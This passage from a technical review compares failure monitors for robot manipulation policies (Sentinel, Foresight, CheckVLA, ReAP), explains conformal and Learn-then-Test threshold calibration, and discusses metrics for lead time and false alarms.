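Sentinel used GPT-4o for the box task and Claude for the cloth task, where it took a majority vote over three prompts. GPT-4o would have flagged nearly every successful run in the cloth task. Newer models may be more reliable, but a team still needs labelled runs of its own task to find out.

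The alarms also come late. In the box task, which has a limit of 24 seconds, GPT-4o's alarms came after 21 seconds on average. In the cloth task, which has a limit of about 13 seconds, Claude's alarms came after 12 seconds. By then the model is mostly checking whether the robot has finished. These times come from recorded runs and exclude the wait for the model's answer, which averaged 14 seconds for GPT-4o. With that wait, the average alarm in the box task would arrive after the run had ended.

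A smaller specialised model is faster. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) tested RoboMeter, a model pretrained on robot runs to estimate how much of a task is complete. They fine-tuned it on their own runs and raised an alarm when its estimate fell below the range seen in successful runs. RoboMeter took 0.11 seconds to respond and reached a balanced accuracy of 74% for OpenVLA and 83% for π0 on LIBERO-10. It still gave high progress estimates in some failed runs.

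### From predicted futures to a failure score

In 2024, Huihan Liu and colleagues introduced a monitor that uses a learned model to predict how a policy's run would continue, whereas a progress monitor judges what has already happened. It checks for unfamiliar states and for states resembling those in which people had taken over. These human interventions serve as the failure labels. A follow-up, Sirius-Fleet, extended the idea to fleets of robots doing many tasks.

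In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used the final outcome of each run instead of labelled interventions. Their world model builds on V-JEPA 2-AC, which predicts image features instead of pixels. They kept the image encoder fixed and used robot runs to train the part that predicts the effects of actions. At each planning step, the model receives eight recent frames and the new action chunk, and outputs 1,408 numbers describing the expected result. A small transformer computes a failure score from the predictions made so far in the run.

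The next table compares this monitor with the best of five alternatives on each measure.

| Tests | Average length of successful runs | AUROC: Foresight / best other | Balanced accuracy: Foresight / best other |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 253 steps | 0.89 / 0.91 | 94% / 88% |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 steps | 0.84 / 0.83 | 80% / 77% |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 steps | 0.76 / 0.72 | 78% / 64% |

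The advantage in balanced accuracy is largest on the longest tasks, which are household chores that combine driving and handling objects. But Zhang, Lu and colleagues chose each method's threshold setting to maximize its balanced accuracy, so those figures are optimistic. The differences in AUROC, which this choice doesn't affect, are small.

Foresight doesn't read the policy's internal activity, so it can monitor a policy other than the one it was trained on. On a real robot arm, a version trained on π0.5's runs reached an AUROC of 0.94 on runs by ACT, a smaller policy. A version trained on ACT's runs reached only 0.56 on π0.5's. Zhang, Lu and colleagues suggest that π0.5 recovers from mistakes that ACT doesn't. If π0.5 misses a toy lion, for example, it may pick up the banana and then return for the lion. ACT's runs may contain no such recoveries, so a monitor trained only on them may classify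 the missed lion as a failure.

### CheckVLA: comparing the prediction with what happens

Foresight never checks its predictions against what the camera later records. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CheckVLA*, use that comparison as their signal. Their policy plans 50 actions at a time and executes them over five seconds without looking at a new image. The monitor does receive new images during that time, and it processes each one as follows:

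1. The world model predicts the features of the next image from the latest image and the actions the robot is about to execute.
2. When the next image arrives, the monitor measures the distance between its features and the prediction.
3. It subtracts the average distance in successful runs and divides by the standard deviation. If successful runs average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a distance of 0.16 becomes 3.
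4. A small network combines recent values into a risk between 0 and 1, because contact or a brief occlusion can produce a large value in a single image.

Liu, Sun and colleagues tested this in simulation by pushing or moving objects, pushing the robot's base, or offsetting its joints during 12 household tasks. They count an alarm as timely if it comes after the disturbance begins and while a new plan could still rescue the run. They set every threshold in the table so that about 5% of successful runs trigger a false alarm.

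| Signal | Failures with a timely alarm |
|---|---|
| CheckVLA | 77.9% |
| World model without actions | 48.6% |
| World model trained with mismatched actions | 37.9% |
| Probe on the policy's features, read once per chunk | 68.6% |
| The same probe, recomputed for each new image | 73.1% |

The second and third rows are good evidence that the actions matter. Without the actions, a world model can't distinguish a cup the robot lifted from one that something knocked. Recomputing the policy probe for each image cuts CheckVLA's lead over it from 9.3 points to 4.8, so about half of the lead comes from fresher information. But each recomputation requires running the policy again, which takes about 344 milliseconds, and the robot needs a new command every 100 milliseconds.

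In normal operation, CheckVLA predicts only the next 0.1 seconds, so it has little ability to foresee the disturbance itself. It can still warn before the task fails because a slip or a push often takes several seconds to ruin a run.

### ReAP: from recognising failure to predicting it

ReAP tries to estimate risk before the robot executes the plan. Liu, Qing and colleagues first train a detector that recognises failure in the current image. A fixed image encoder, DINOv2, turns the camera views into features, and a small trainable network compresses these into 256 numbers. A final risk layer converts them into a risk between 0 and 1. The training target is 0 throughout successful runs, while in failed runs it rises linearly from 0 at the first step to 1 at the last.

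The researchers then keep the detector unchanged and train a predictor. The predictor uses the current image features and the planned actions to estimate what the detector's 256 numbers will be after those actions, ten steps later for most policies and one step later for OpenVLA. The detector's risk layer then scores this estimate, so a plan that would knock over a bottle can get a high risk score while the bottle is still standing. ReAP raises an alarm when either the current or the predicted risk crosses its own threshold.

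The table compares it with whichever other monitor had the highest balanced accuracy. Alarm time is the share of a run elapsed at the first alarm, averaged over all failed runs. A missed failure counts as 100%. RoboTwin is a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots.

| Policy and tests | ReAP: balanced accuracy | ReAP: alarm time | Best other: balanced accuracy | Best other: alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
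| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 77.0% | 33% | 80.8% (FIPER) | 81% |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 86.5% | 40% | 87.4% (RND) | 41% |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | 78.5% | 31% | 81.5% (FIPER) | 49% |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 77.9% | 59% | 63.6% (SAFE-LSTM) | 80% |

In two of these settings, ReAP raises alarms earlier but is a few points less accurate. For Fast-WAM, it is both earlier and more accurate. For π0, it has no clear advantage over RND, which needs no failed runs.

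An early alarm is useful only if false alarms are rare. At one threshold setting, ReAP caught 62 of OpenVLA's 75 failures but also flagged 21 of its 75 successes. For π0, it caught 51 of 60 failures and flagged only 3 of 90 successes. Its alarms preceded the labelled failure onset by an average of 8% of the run for OpenVLA (about 43 of 535 frames) and 4.5% for π0. These averages leave out missed failures, and the onsets are approximate labels from a vision-language model. A monitor that raises many false alarms will also raise some very early alarms in failed runs by chance, which increases the average lead.

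Prediction contributes little to the early alarms. Used alone, the predictor raised alarms earlier than the detector by only 0.5 to 4.4% of the run, depending on the policy. For π0, predicting one step ahead worked about as well as predicting ten. The training target made a much larger difference. When Liu, Qing and colleagues replaced the rising target with a label of 1 at every step of OpenVLA's failed runs, the detector's average alarm was delayed from 45% to 95% of the run. The rising target seems to produce most of the early alarms, but it also rewards a score that simply increases with time.

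Their test of the planned actions is less convincing than CheckVLA's. A predictor retrained with all actions set to zero had a balanced accuracy of 60%, against 76% for the full version. But the detector alone, which never receives actions, reached 74%. The zero-action predictor would have matched that by leaving the detector's output unchanged, so its low score probably reflects a training problem as well as the missing actions. Replacing the actions with those from another run of the same task, without retraining, lowered the full predictor's accuracy to 67%. The full predictor therefore uses the actions, but this test doesn't measure how much they add to a good detector.

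On a real two-armed robot, ReAP reached a balanced accuracy of 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes, with 40 test runs per task. It scored highest on the first two tasks and tied with FIPER on the third. New tasks were much harder, and ReAP's balanced accuracy fell to 68% on three LIBERO tasks left out of training. That was only slightly above RND's 66%, even though the thresholds came from successful runs of those same tasks.

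### Delay and errors under visual shift

The time each query takes determines how often a monitor can check the run. The table also includes *Pre-VLA* (2026), in which a separate model rates each action chunk before the robot executes it. *Pre-VLA* reports that average LIBERO success rose from 30.8% to 37.6%, which measures the benefit of screening action chunks rather than the accuracy of alarms.

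| Second model | Time per query |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o in Sentinel | 14 s |
| *Pre-VLA* | 184 ms |
| Foresight | 184 ms |
| RoboMeter | 109 ms |
| CheckVLA | 16 ms or less in 95% of queries |
| ReAP's predictor | 14 ms, after 67 ms for the policy's plan |
| ReAP's detector | 10 ms |

Hardware differs between studies, so only the large gaps are meaningful. A delay of 184 milliseconds is acceptable if the robot plans once every few seconds, but too long for checking every image at ten images per second.

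A second model can also make errors if it uses the same displaced or blurred camera as the policy. It can raise false alarms while the policy still works, or miss a failure because both models misinterpret the scene.

CheckVLA provides the most direct evidence on false alarms. Liu, Sun and colleagues kept the threshold fixed and introduced mild changes that rarely affected the task. False alarms rose from 4.8% to 6.1% with slight camera jitter, 7.4% with brief partial occlusion and 5.6% with a changed background. When the training data left out examples of harmless changes, false alarms averaged 14.8% across the mild changes, compared with 6.5% when it included them. At least two of the tested kinds of change were absent from those examples, so memorisation does not fully explain the benefit.

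These tests don't measure missed failures under a shifted camera, because the robot succeeded in 97% of the runs without intervention. CheckVLA's failure tests disturbed the robot or the objects, and Sentinel's tests changed the objects' size or position. ReAP's transfer tests changed the task or the policy. We still know little about how well these monitors detect failures caused by large camera or lighting changes.

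### When a second model adds to the policy's own signals

Liu, Sun and colleagues grouped runs without artificial disturbances by whether each of two scores was high, meaning above its own threshold. The scores were the world model's risk and the best of their policy-based scores, which they call policy uncertainty.

| Policy uncertainty | World-model risk | Share of runs | Failure rate | Share of all failures |
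|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 52% | 12% | 25% |
| High | Low | 14% | 18% | 10% |
| Low | High | 25% | 48% | 48% |
| High | High | 9% | 45% | 16% |

Nearly half the failures occurred in runs where policy uncertainty was low but the world model's risk estimate was high. An alarm based on the world model alone would catch about 65% of the failures. Adding an alarm for high policy uncertainty would catch another 10% of failures but also flag another 15% of the successes.

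The same table implies that the world model flagged about 24% of successful runs, which is hard to reconcile with the 4.8% in the main test. The researchers selected these runs to include every labelled failure and a matched set of successes, so the rate may be different in ordinary use. Even so, a team should measure false alarms on its own runs before relying on the 4.8% figure.

The best choice of second model depends on which failures the policy's own signals miss. A world model suits slips, collisions and other events during a long chunk, when the policy's scores are out of date. It is less useful when the robot neatly picks up the wrong object, because the actions then have the effect that the world model predicts. Foresight and ReAP could learn to recognise such a run from examples, but neither takes the instruction as input. A vision-language model receives a description of the task,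 so it could detect the wrong object if it interprets the video correctly and answers in time.

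## Setting the alarm threshold

Many of the monitors described so far set their alarm threshold by conformal calibration, which uses the scores of successful runs to keep the false-alarm rate below a target, α.

### Calibrating a constant threshold

The simplest version has four steps:

1. Record n successful runs that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Note the highest score in each run.
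3. Sort these n values from smallest to largest.
4. Multiply (n + 1) by (1 − α) and round up to a whole number k. The k-th smallest value is the threshold.

With 50 runs and a 5% target, 51 × 0.95 is 48.45, so the threshold is the 49th smallest value.

If a new successful run resembles the 50 calibration runs, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top two, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%. This reasoning assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed, so it works for any failure score.

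Ranking whole runs matters because a single high score anywhere in a run triggers an alarm. If 5% of the steps in successful runs exceeded the threshold and steps were independent, 87% of successful runs with 40 planning steps would contain a false alarm. Real steps are correlated, which would lower this figure but not remove the problem. This is why the threshold that Römer and colleagues set separately for each step has no guarantee.

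A small calibration set limits how low the false-alarm target can be. The monitor in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs per task and a 5% target, so its threshold is the largest of the 19 values. With 18 runs, the formula would call for the 19th smallest of 18 values, which doesn't exist, so the threshold would be infinite and the monitor would never raise an alarm. On their real robot, Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 successes for calibration, so they could not set a target below about 7%.

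Römer and colleagues calibrated on 10 successful runs in their real-world tasks and averaged their results over ten targets from 1% to 10%. With 10 runs, the ranking argument holds only for the 10% target. They also trained the novelty score on the same runs, which violates the guarantee's conditions. A novelty score tends to be lower on its own training runs than on new ones, so the threshold may be too low. They report that reusing the runs worked well in practice.

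### What the guarantee covers

The false-alarm rate stays below the target on average across new runs and all the calibration sets a team might have collected. A team has only one calibration set, and the threshold it gives may have a false-alarm rate above the target. With 50 calibration runs and a 5% target, about 28% of possible calibration sets give a true false-alarm rate above 5%, and about 3% give a rate above 10%. With 19 runs, these figures rise to about 38% and 14%.

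*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) sets a threshold on each of 32 random halves of the calibration runs and averages the 32 thresholds. This makes the final threshold less dependent on one unusual run, but it adds no information beyond those runs.

The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that the monitor detects failures. A monitor that assigned scores at random would meet a 5% false-alarm target but catch only about 5% of failures. Guaranteeing a limit on missed failures requires failed runs in the calibration set.

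### A threshold that changes during the run

Scores often follow a regular course in successful runs, for example rising when the gripper touches an object. A constant threshold has to clear the highest normal peak, so it is too lenient for the rest of the run. FAIL-Detect and FIPER can instead use a conformal band, a threshold that follows the normal course of the score. Xu and colleagues build it as follows:

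1. Split the successful calibration runs into two groups.
2. From the first group, compute the mean score μ(t) and a spread s(t) for each step t. The spread can be constant, or it can be the largest deviation from the mean at that step, leaving out the most extreme runs.
3. For each run in the second group, compute (score − μ(t)) / s(t) at every step and keep the largest value.
4. Choose h so that a share 1 − α of these largest values lie at or below it. The threshold at step t is μ(t) + h·s(t).

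If h is 2, a step with a mean of 0.20 and a spread of 0.05 has a threshold of 0.30. A later step with a mean of 0.40 and a spread of 0.10 has a threshold of 0.60. A score of 0.45 would raise an alarm at the earlier step but not at the later one. Step 3 keeps one number per run, so the false-alarm target applies to the whole run, as it does with a constant threshold.

The band helps most when the score of a successful run changes greatly over time. STAC's score is a running sum, so even successful runs end with a high score. When Xu and colleagues replaced STAC's constant threshold with a band, alarms came earlier in all eight combinations of task and condition. On the task of placing a square nut on a rod, the alarm came at step 119 on average instead of step 352, while successful runs took 151 steps on average. Accuracy, measured as a weighted average of the detection rate and the share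 of successes without an alarm, rose in five combinations and fell in three, once from 0.72 to 0.46.

For other scores, a constant threshold can be better. With VLA-TuG's score and a 10% target, Podolinsky and colleagues measured false-alarm rates of 9.3% for a constant threshold and 9.8% for a band on new runs of familiar tasks. The constant threshold caught 53% of failures by their onset, compared with 34% for the band. In FIPER, the band did better than a constant threshold when an alarm required both scores to be high, but worse when one high score was enough.

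A band also needs more data, because it divides the calibration runs between two tasks. In Xu and colleagues' real-robot tests, the width came from only 12 to 23 runs. Changing α between 1% and 10% had little effect, because several small values of α gave the same deviation. The band also compares runs by time step, so a robot that pauses and then succeeds may fall outside the band because its otherwise normal scores come late. Plotting the scores of successful runs before choosing a band would show whether they follow a similar pattern over time.

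### Why a shift breaks the guarantee

The ranking argument requires exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new run with any calibration run wouldn't change the joint distribution of their scores. A shifted camera breaks this assumption if it changes the scores of successful runs. Suppose the highest scores of successful runs follow a normal distribution and 5% of them exceed the threshold. If the shift raises every score by one standard deviation, 26% of successful runs will trigger an alarm. If the shift lowers the scores, the monitor will raise fewer false alarms but may miss failures. Collecting more calibration runs with the original camera setup doesn't help in either case.

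VLA-TuG's constant threshold shows the size of the effect when the task changes. The table gives average false-alarm rates over 14 experiments on LIBERO-X.

| Target | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.3% | 15.6% |
| 20% | 19.2% | 37.2% |
| 30% | 28.6% | 56.9% |

The rates stayed close to the targets on familiar tasks but were 1.5 to 2 times the targets on new ones. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore limits STAC's false-alarm guarantee to test runs drawn independently from the same distribution as the calibration runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* points out that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behavior can also break exchangeability.

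Despite this, researchers commonly calibrate on familiar tasks and test on new ones, as both *SAFE* and Park and colleagues do. Park and colleagues argue that their threshold transfers because successful runs' scores looked similar on both sets of tasks. This check is reasonable, but it has to be repeated for each monitor and each kind of shift.

### SAFECAST: training and calibrating on altered runs

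If a team can guess which changes the robot will meet, it can include them in the calibration set. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) build on the *SAFE* monitor with contrast sets, which are runs with an altered scene or instruction but the same goal. In simulation, they add distracting objects to LIBERO scenes or rephrase the instruction, then run the policy again. They use the new runs to train the probe, calibrate its band, or both. They test on runs from LIBERO-Plus and from a real arm facing new objects, clutter, changed lighting and new starting positions.

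The table gives F1 at a false-alarm target of 10%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are true, so it is high only if both are. The last column gives the F1 of a program that raises an alarm in every run.

| Policy and tests | *SAFE* | Altered runs in training | Altered runs in calibration | Both | Always alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
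| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| π0, real robot | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Most of the benefit at this target comes from altering the training data. Adding altered runs only to the calibration data helped π0 in simulation but made almost no difference in the other three settings. On the real robot, altering only the training data worked better than altering both sets, possibly because altered successful runs have higher scores. Including them in calibration therefore raises the threshold, which reduces detections as well as false alarms.

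The last column shows a weakness of F1. When most runs fail, a program that always raises an alarm gets a high F1 even though it interrupts every successful run. On the real robot, no version clearly beat that program's F1 at the 10% false-alarm target. F1 also doesn't show whether the false-alarm rate met that target.

Rajaprakash and colleagues average their main results over nine target false-alarm rates from 10% to 90%, five of which allow false alarms in at least half of successful runs. On this average, the full version of their method improved on *SAFE* in all four settings. It also improved what they call ROC-AUC, for example from 0.33 to 0.45 for π0 in simulation. They measure only the area under the part of the curve that their thresholds reach, so a value below 0.5 does not mean worse than chance, and the figures aren't comparable with AUROC in other studies. The largest gain,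 from 0.59 to 0.80 for OpenVLA, was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

Rajaprakash and colleagues found that using only distracting objects and rephrased instructions generally worked better than also adding all the other changes they tried, such as lighting and table textures.

Calibrating on a mixture of runs does not restore exchangeability under arbitrary shift. Even when new runs match the mixture in the calibration set, the guarantee covers only the average false-alarm rate over that mixture. If half the runs are plain and half altered, a 10% average could mean 2% in plain runs and 18% in altered ones. A team that cares about one condition needs enough successful runs from it to calibrate a separate threshold.

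### Reweighting old runs or updating the threshold

Weighted conformal calibration adjusts the threshold for a known change in conditions without collecting new successful runs. Suppose a quarter of the calibration runs took place in dim light, but three quarters of future runs will. Each dim run gets a weight of 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, each bright run gets a weight of 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3, and the threshold is set from a weighted ranking of the runs. This works if future dim runs resemble those in the calibration set, but it can't help if the calibration set contains no dim runs.

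The proportions of a real shift are rarely known, so the weights must be estimated by comparing old and new inputs. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) identifies evaluating such weights in high-dimensional spaces as a major practical obstacle, and camera images are high-dimensional. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) estimates the weights for text classifiers by training a logistic regression to tell old inputs from new ones, but describes its version as a heuristic without the formal guarantee. None of the robot monitors discussed so far uses such weights.

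Adaptive methods instead correct the threshold as results come in. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, update it after each successful run:

new threshold = old threshold + η × (A − α)

Here A is 1 if the run triggered a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and η scales the adjustment. With the paper's settings, η = 0.05 and α = 0.10, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. One false alarm therefore balances nine successes without one, which matches the target of false alarms in 10% of successful runs. The threshold doesn't change after failures, because an alarm in a failed run isn't false.

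This rule does not require the scores to be exchangeable. For scores between 0 and 1, the false-alarm rate over the first N successes differs from the target by at most (1 + η) / (ηN), which is 21/N with these settings. The bound is 21 percentage points after 100 successes and about 2 points after 1,000. It limits only the average over all successes so far, so false alarms can surge just after a change even if the long-term average is close to the target. In simulation, the rate stayed near 10% except when lighting and objects changed together.

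The method also assumes that someone learns how each run would have ended without intervention. In Jadhav and colleagues' tests, the monitor never stops the robot, so every run continues to its end. If an alarm does stop the robot, nobody knows whether the run would have succeeded, so the rule is missing its most important input.

Adjusting the threshold cannot help if the score no longer ranks failures above successes. On 434 recorded real-robot runs of four VLAs, Jadhav and colleagues' monitor had an AUROC of 0.62 on the task it was trained on, which fell to 0.54 after a switch to another task or version of the policy. Their full method therefore also refits the last layer of the monitor's network after every run, using the outcome as the label. This raised AUROC after the switch to 0.66, compared with 0.61 for retraining from scratch at the moment of the switch. Even at 0.66, the score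 misranks about one in three pairs of a failed and a successful run.

### Learn-then-Test: limiting false alarms and late detections together

Conformal calibration on successful runs can't set a minimum detection rate. Podolinsky and colleagues set one for VLA-TuG with Learn-then-Test, a general statistical method that also needs failed runs with labelled failure onsets. They choose two targets, such as a false-alarm rate of at most 20% and an early detection rate of at least 35%, and test 181 candidate thresholds.

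A candidate passes if two probabilities are both at most 0.25%. The first is the chance of seeing so few false alarms if the true false-alarm rate were 20%. The second is the chance of seeing so few missed or late detections if the true early detection rate were only 35%. With 80 successful runs, this allows at most six false alarms, or 7.5%. With 100 failed runs, the monitor has to catch about half of the failures by their onset.

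The limit is so strict because testing many candidates makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. Podolinsky and colleagues start at 40 points in the list and move upwards from each until a candidate fails. They divide a total error probability of 10% equally among the 40 starts, which gives 0.25% each. Among the thresholds that pass, they choose the one with the highest early detection rate on the calibration runs. If none passes, the method abstains and returns no threshold.

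With at least 90% probability over the choice of calibration set, any threshold the method returns meets both targets on exchangeable runs. This guarantee is stronger than that of conformal calibration, which holds only on average over calibration sets, but it needs more data. With 14 successful runs, as on the real robot, the method could not certify a 30% false-alarm target even if none of those runs raised an alarm.

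Of the 14 LIBERO-X experiments, three are on new tasks, three on new signatures and eight on new skills. Each uses 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures for calibration. The table shows how often the false-alarm target held, first on familiar tasks and then on new ones. For Learn-then-Test, the percentages cover only the experiments in which it returned a threshold.

| False-alarm target | Early detection target | Learn-then-Test abstained | Learn-then-Test: target held | Constant threshold: target held | Band: target held |
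|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | – | 14 of 14 | – | 57% / 50% | 71% / 36% |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 100% / 86% | 57% / 14% | 64% / 29% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 100% / 71% | 57% / 21% | 79% / 21% |
| 25% | 35% | 6 of 14 | 100% / 75% | 57% / 7% | 79% / 7% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 100% / 86% | 57% / 0% | 71% / 7% |
| 40% | 55% | 4 of 14 | 100% / 60% | 64% / 0% | 64% / 0% |
| 50% | 65% | 4 of 14 | 100% / 40% | 71% / 0% | 50% / 0% |

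The early detection target also held in every certified experiment on familiar tasks, and in 57% to 90% of them on new tasks. The method abstained every time at a false-alarm target of 10%. With 80 successes, a threshold could pass only if it caused at most one false alarm, and a threshold high enough to do that misses many failures. The abstentions in the other rows partly reflect the choice of early detection targets. For each false-alarm target, Podolinsky and colleagues report the highest early detection target that passed in at least half of the experiments.

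On familiar tasks, the conformal results were close to their target rates on average, and some variation between experiments is expected because a method that meets its target on average will exceed it in some and fall below it in others. The results are therefore better than they look. Anyone who needs the target to hold for a particular robot would still prefer Learn-then-Test's stronger guarantee.

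Neither guarantee applies on new tasks. Learn-then-Test does better there largely because it leaves a wide safety margin. At a 20% target, its thresholds gave average false-alarm rates of 10.4% on familiar tasks and 15.5% on new ones, and caught 58% and 37% of failures by their onset. An ordinary conformal threshold with a 10% target had almost the same averages, with false-alarm rates of 9.3% and 15.6% and early detection rates of 53% and 35%. A team that expects a moderate shift could therefore get much of the same protection from a stricter conformal target, but it would not get a tested minimum for early detection or a warning when the calibration data can't support its targets.

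The percentages on new tasks are also imprecise because the 14 experiments use only ten different sets of held-out tasks.

### How many alarms are true

An operator who has just heard an alarm wants to know the probability that this run will fail. That depends on how often the policy fails as well as on the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates. By Bayes' rule, if π is the share of runs that fail, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

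πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Suppose a policy fails in 14% of its runs and the monitor detects 80% of the failures. In 1,000 runs there are 140 failures, of which 112 trigger an alarm, and 860 successes. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, 43 successes also trigger an alarm, so 112 of the 155 alarms (72%) are true. With a false-alarm rate of 25% and the same detection rate, there are 215 false alarms, and only 34% of alarms are true.

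Learn-then-Test's two targets give a lower limit for the share of alarms that are true, because the detection rate is at least as high as the early detection rate. With targets of 20% and 35%, Podolinsky and colleagues calculate that at least 71% of alarms are true. The actual share on familiar tasks was about 90%. The limit is this high because more than half of their LIBERO-X runs fail. For a policy that fails in 14% of its runs, the same targets guarantee a share of only 22%.

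A shift can change the failure rate and the false-alarm rate together. If a moved camera raises the policy's failure rate from 14% to 50% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 25%, and the monitor still detects 80% of failures, the share of true alarms rises slightly, from 72% to 76%, even though the monitor interrupts five times as large a share of successful runs. The share of true alarms is therefore a poor check on whether the threshold still suits the conditions. Estimating it also requires a current failure rate, which Podolinsky and colleagues suggest tracking with a moving average over recent runs.

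## Measuring lead time and false alarms

An alarm at the last step of a failed run counts as correct, although it comes too late to act on. Several metrics therefore account for when the alarm comes. They measure different things, so the same monitor can score well on one and poorly on another.

### Six measures on the same ten runs

Suppose a policy makes ten attempts, each with a limit of 200 steps. Four fail, each with failure onset at step 90. The monitor raises alarms in three of the failed runs, at steps 40, 100 and 180, and misses the fourth. It also raises an alarm in one of the six successful runs. It detects 75% of the failures and raises no alarm in 83% of the successes, so its balanced accuracy is 0.79, but only one of the four failures triggers an alarm before onset.

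- Lead time is the onset minus the first alarm. Here it is +50, −10 and −90 steps, and the missed failure has none.
- The early detection rate is the share of failures with an alarm at or before the onset. Only the alarm at step 40 qualifies, so the rate is 0.25.
- Normalised detection time is the share of the run that has passed at the first alarm, with a missed failure counted as 1. The average is (0.20 + 0.50 + 0.90 + 1) / 4 = 0.65, and lower is better.
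- Time-weighted accuracy credits each detected failure with the share of the run still to come. The credits of 0.80, 0.50, 0.10 and 0 average 0.35. Averaging this with the 0.83 for quiet successes gives 0.59.

Detection time and time-weighted accuracy don't need an onset label, but they measure earliness against the end of the run. The alarm at step 100 therefore earns half credit, although it came ten steps after the mistake. Extending the time limit to 400 steps would lower detection time to 0.45 and raise time-weighted accuracy to 0.69, even if the monitor's alarms came at the same steps.

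The early detection rate depends on the labeled onset, so any error in that label affects the rate. An alarm one step before the onset also counts as much as one 50 steps before.

Average lead times can also mislead. *FailureSpot* (2026) is a monitor trained with onset labels for a small part of its data. Its average alarm comes before the average onset at the threshold with the best balanced accuracy, but most of its alarms could still be late. For example, if the onset were at step 90 in every run, alarms at steps 10, 100 and 100 would average step 70, yet two of the three would be late. When Podolinsky and colleagues scored their version of this monitor run by run, it did about as well as random flagging on new LIBERO-X tasks and skills.

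### What time-weighted accuracy trades away

Time-weighted accuracy is the average of two numbers: 1 minus the detection time, and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm. A ten-point increase in the false-alarm rate therefore lowers the score exactly as much as detecting failures a tenth of the run later. A team whose operators have to answer every alarm may not accept that trade-off.

The formula can also be used to estimate false-alarm rates from published results. In the ReAP tests by Liu and colleagues, Diff-DAgger, a monitor that uses the policy's own training loss as its failure score, raised the earliest alarms on π0's LIBERO-10 runs. Its detection time was 0.16, but its time-weighted accuracy of 0.45 implies false alarms in about 93% of successful runs. On OpenVLA's runs, ReAP had a time-weighted accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.56 for FIPER. The same calculation gives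 false alarms in about 27% of successful runs for ReAP and 7% for FIPER, so ReAP's higher score comes from much earlier alarms and doesn't reveal its higher false-alarm rate.

### Measures that cover many thresholds

All the figures so far depend on the threshold. The next table adds a lower and a higher one to the ten-run example.

| Threshold | Alarms in the four failed runs | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | Time-weighted accuracy | Early detection rate |
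|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Steps 20, 60, 120, 180 | 2 of 6 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Middle | Steps 40, 100, 180, none | 1 of 6 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| High | Steps 70, 130, none, none | 0 of 6 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

The low threshold gives better balanced accuracy and earlier detection, while the high one gives better time-weighted accuracy. Researchers can compare monitors without choosing a threshold by measuring the area under a curve.

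Podolinsky and colleagues' early-detection score is an area of this kind, measured only up to a false-alarm rate of 40% because they consider a monitor with more false alarms impractical. In the example, the early detection rate stays at 25% until the false-alarm rate reaches 33%, then steps up to 50%. This gives a score of 29%, not far above the 20% for random flagging.

Seligmann and colleagues wanted a measure that doesn't require labels for when each failure begins, because they consider that moment arbitrary when a policy can retry a failed step. Their measure, AUCPDT, is the area under the penalised detection time curve, which plots normalised detection time against precision, the share of alarms that are true. The curve starts at a precision equal to the failure rate, which a monitor can reach by raising an alarm at the start of every run.

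In the example, the failure rate is 0.40. The three thresholds give precisions of 0.67, 0.75 and 1, with detection times of 0.475, 0.65 and 0.75. Each increase in precision is multiplied by the detection time at the higher precision:

(0.67 − 0.40) × 0.475 + (0.75 − 0.67) × 0.65 + (1 − 0.75) × 0.75 ≈ 0.37

A lower AUCPDT is better. The worst possible value is 1 minus the failure rate, which is 0.60 here but only 0.20 for a policy that fails in 80% of its runs. AUCPDT is therefore suitable for comparing monitors on the same runs, but not across policies or tasks with different failure rates.

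On X-VLA's LIBERO-Plus runs, STAC had the best precision-recall area of the six scores but the worst AUCPDT (0.31). It separated failures from successes almost perfectly, but only late in the run. VLA-FAIL had the best AUCPDT (0.18).

### False alarms per step, per run and per hour

A false-alarm rate of 1% can describe very different monitors. If it means 1% of steps, successful runs of 200 steps contain two flagged steps on average. Those steps might be spread over most runs or concentrated in a few, and the rate would be the same in both cases.

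A per-run alarm rate counts a run once, however many alarms it contains. This suits a monitor that stops the robot at the first alarm. If an operator can dismiss an alarm and let the robot continue, the number of separate alarms matters too. Counting them requires a rule for when consecutive flagged steps belong to one alarm, and different rules give different counts.

The number of false alarms per hour measures how often someone has to respond unnecessarily, and it depends on how long the task takes. A robot that completes 120 successful runs an hour, with false alarms in 5% of them, interrupts its operator at least six times an hour. If each run takes ten minutes, the same 5% means about one interruption every three hours.

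### An alarm at any time or at a fixed step

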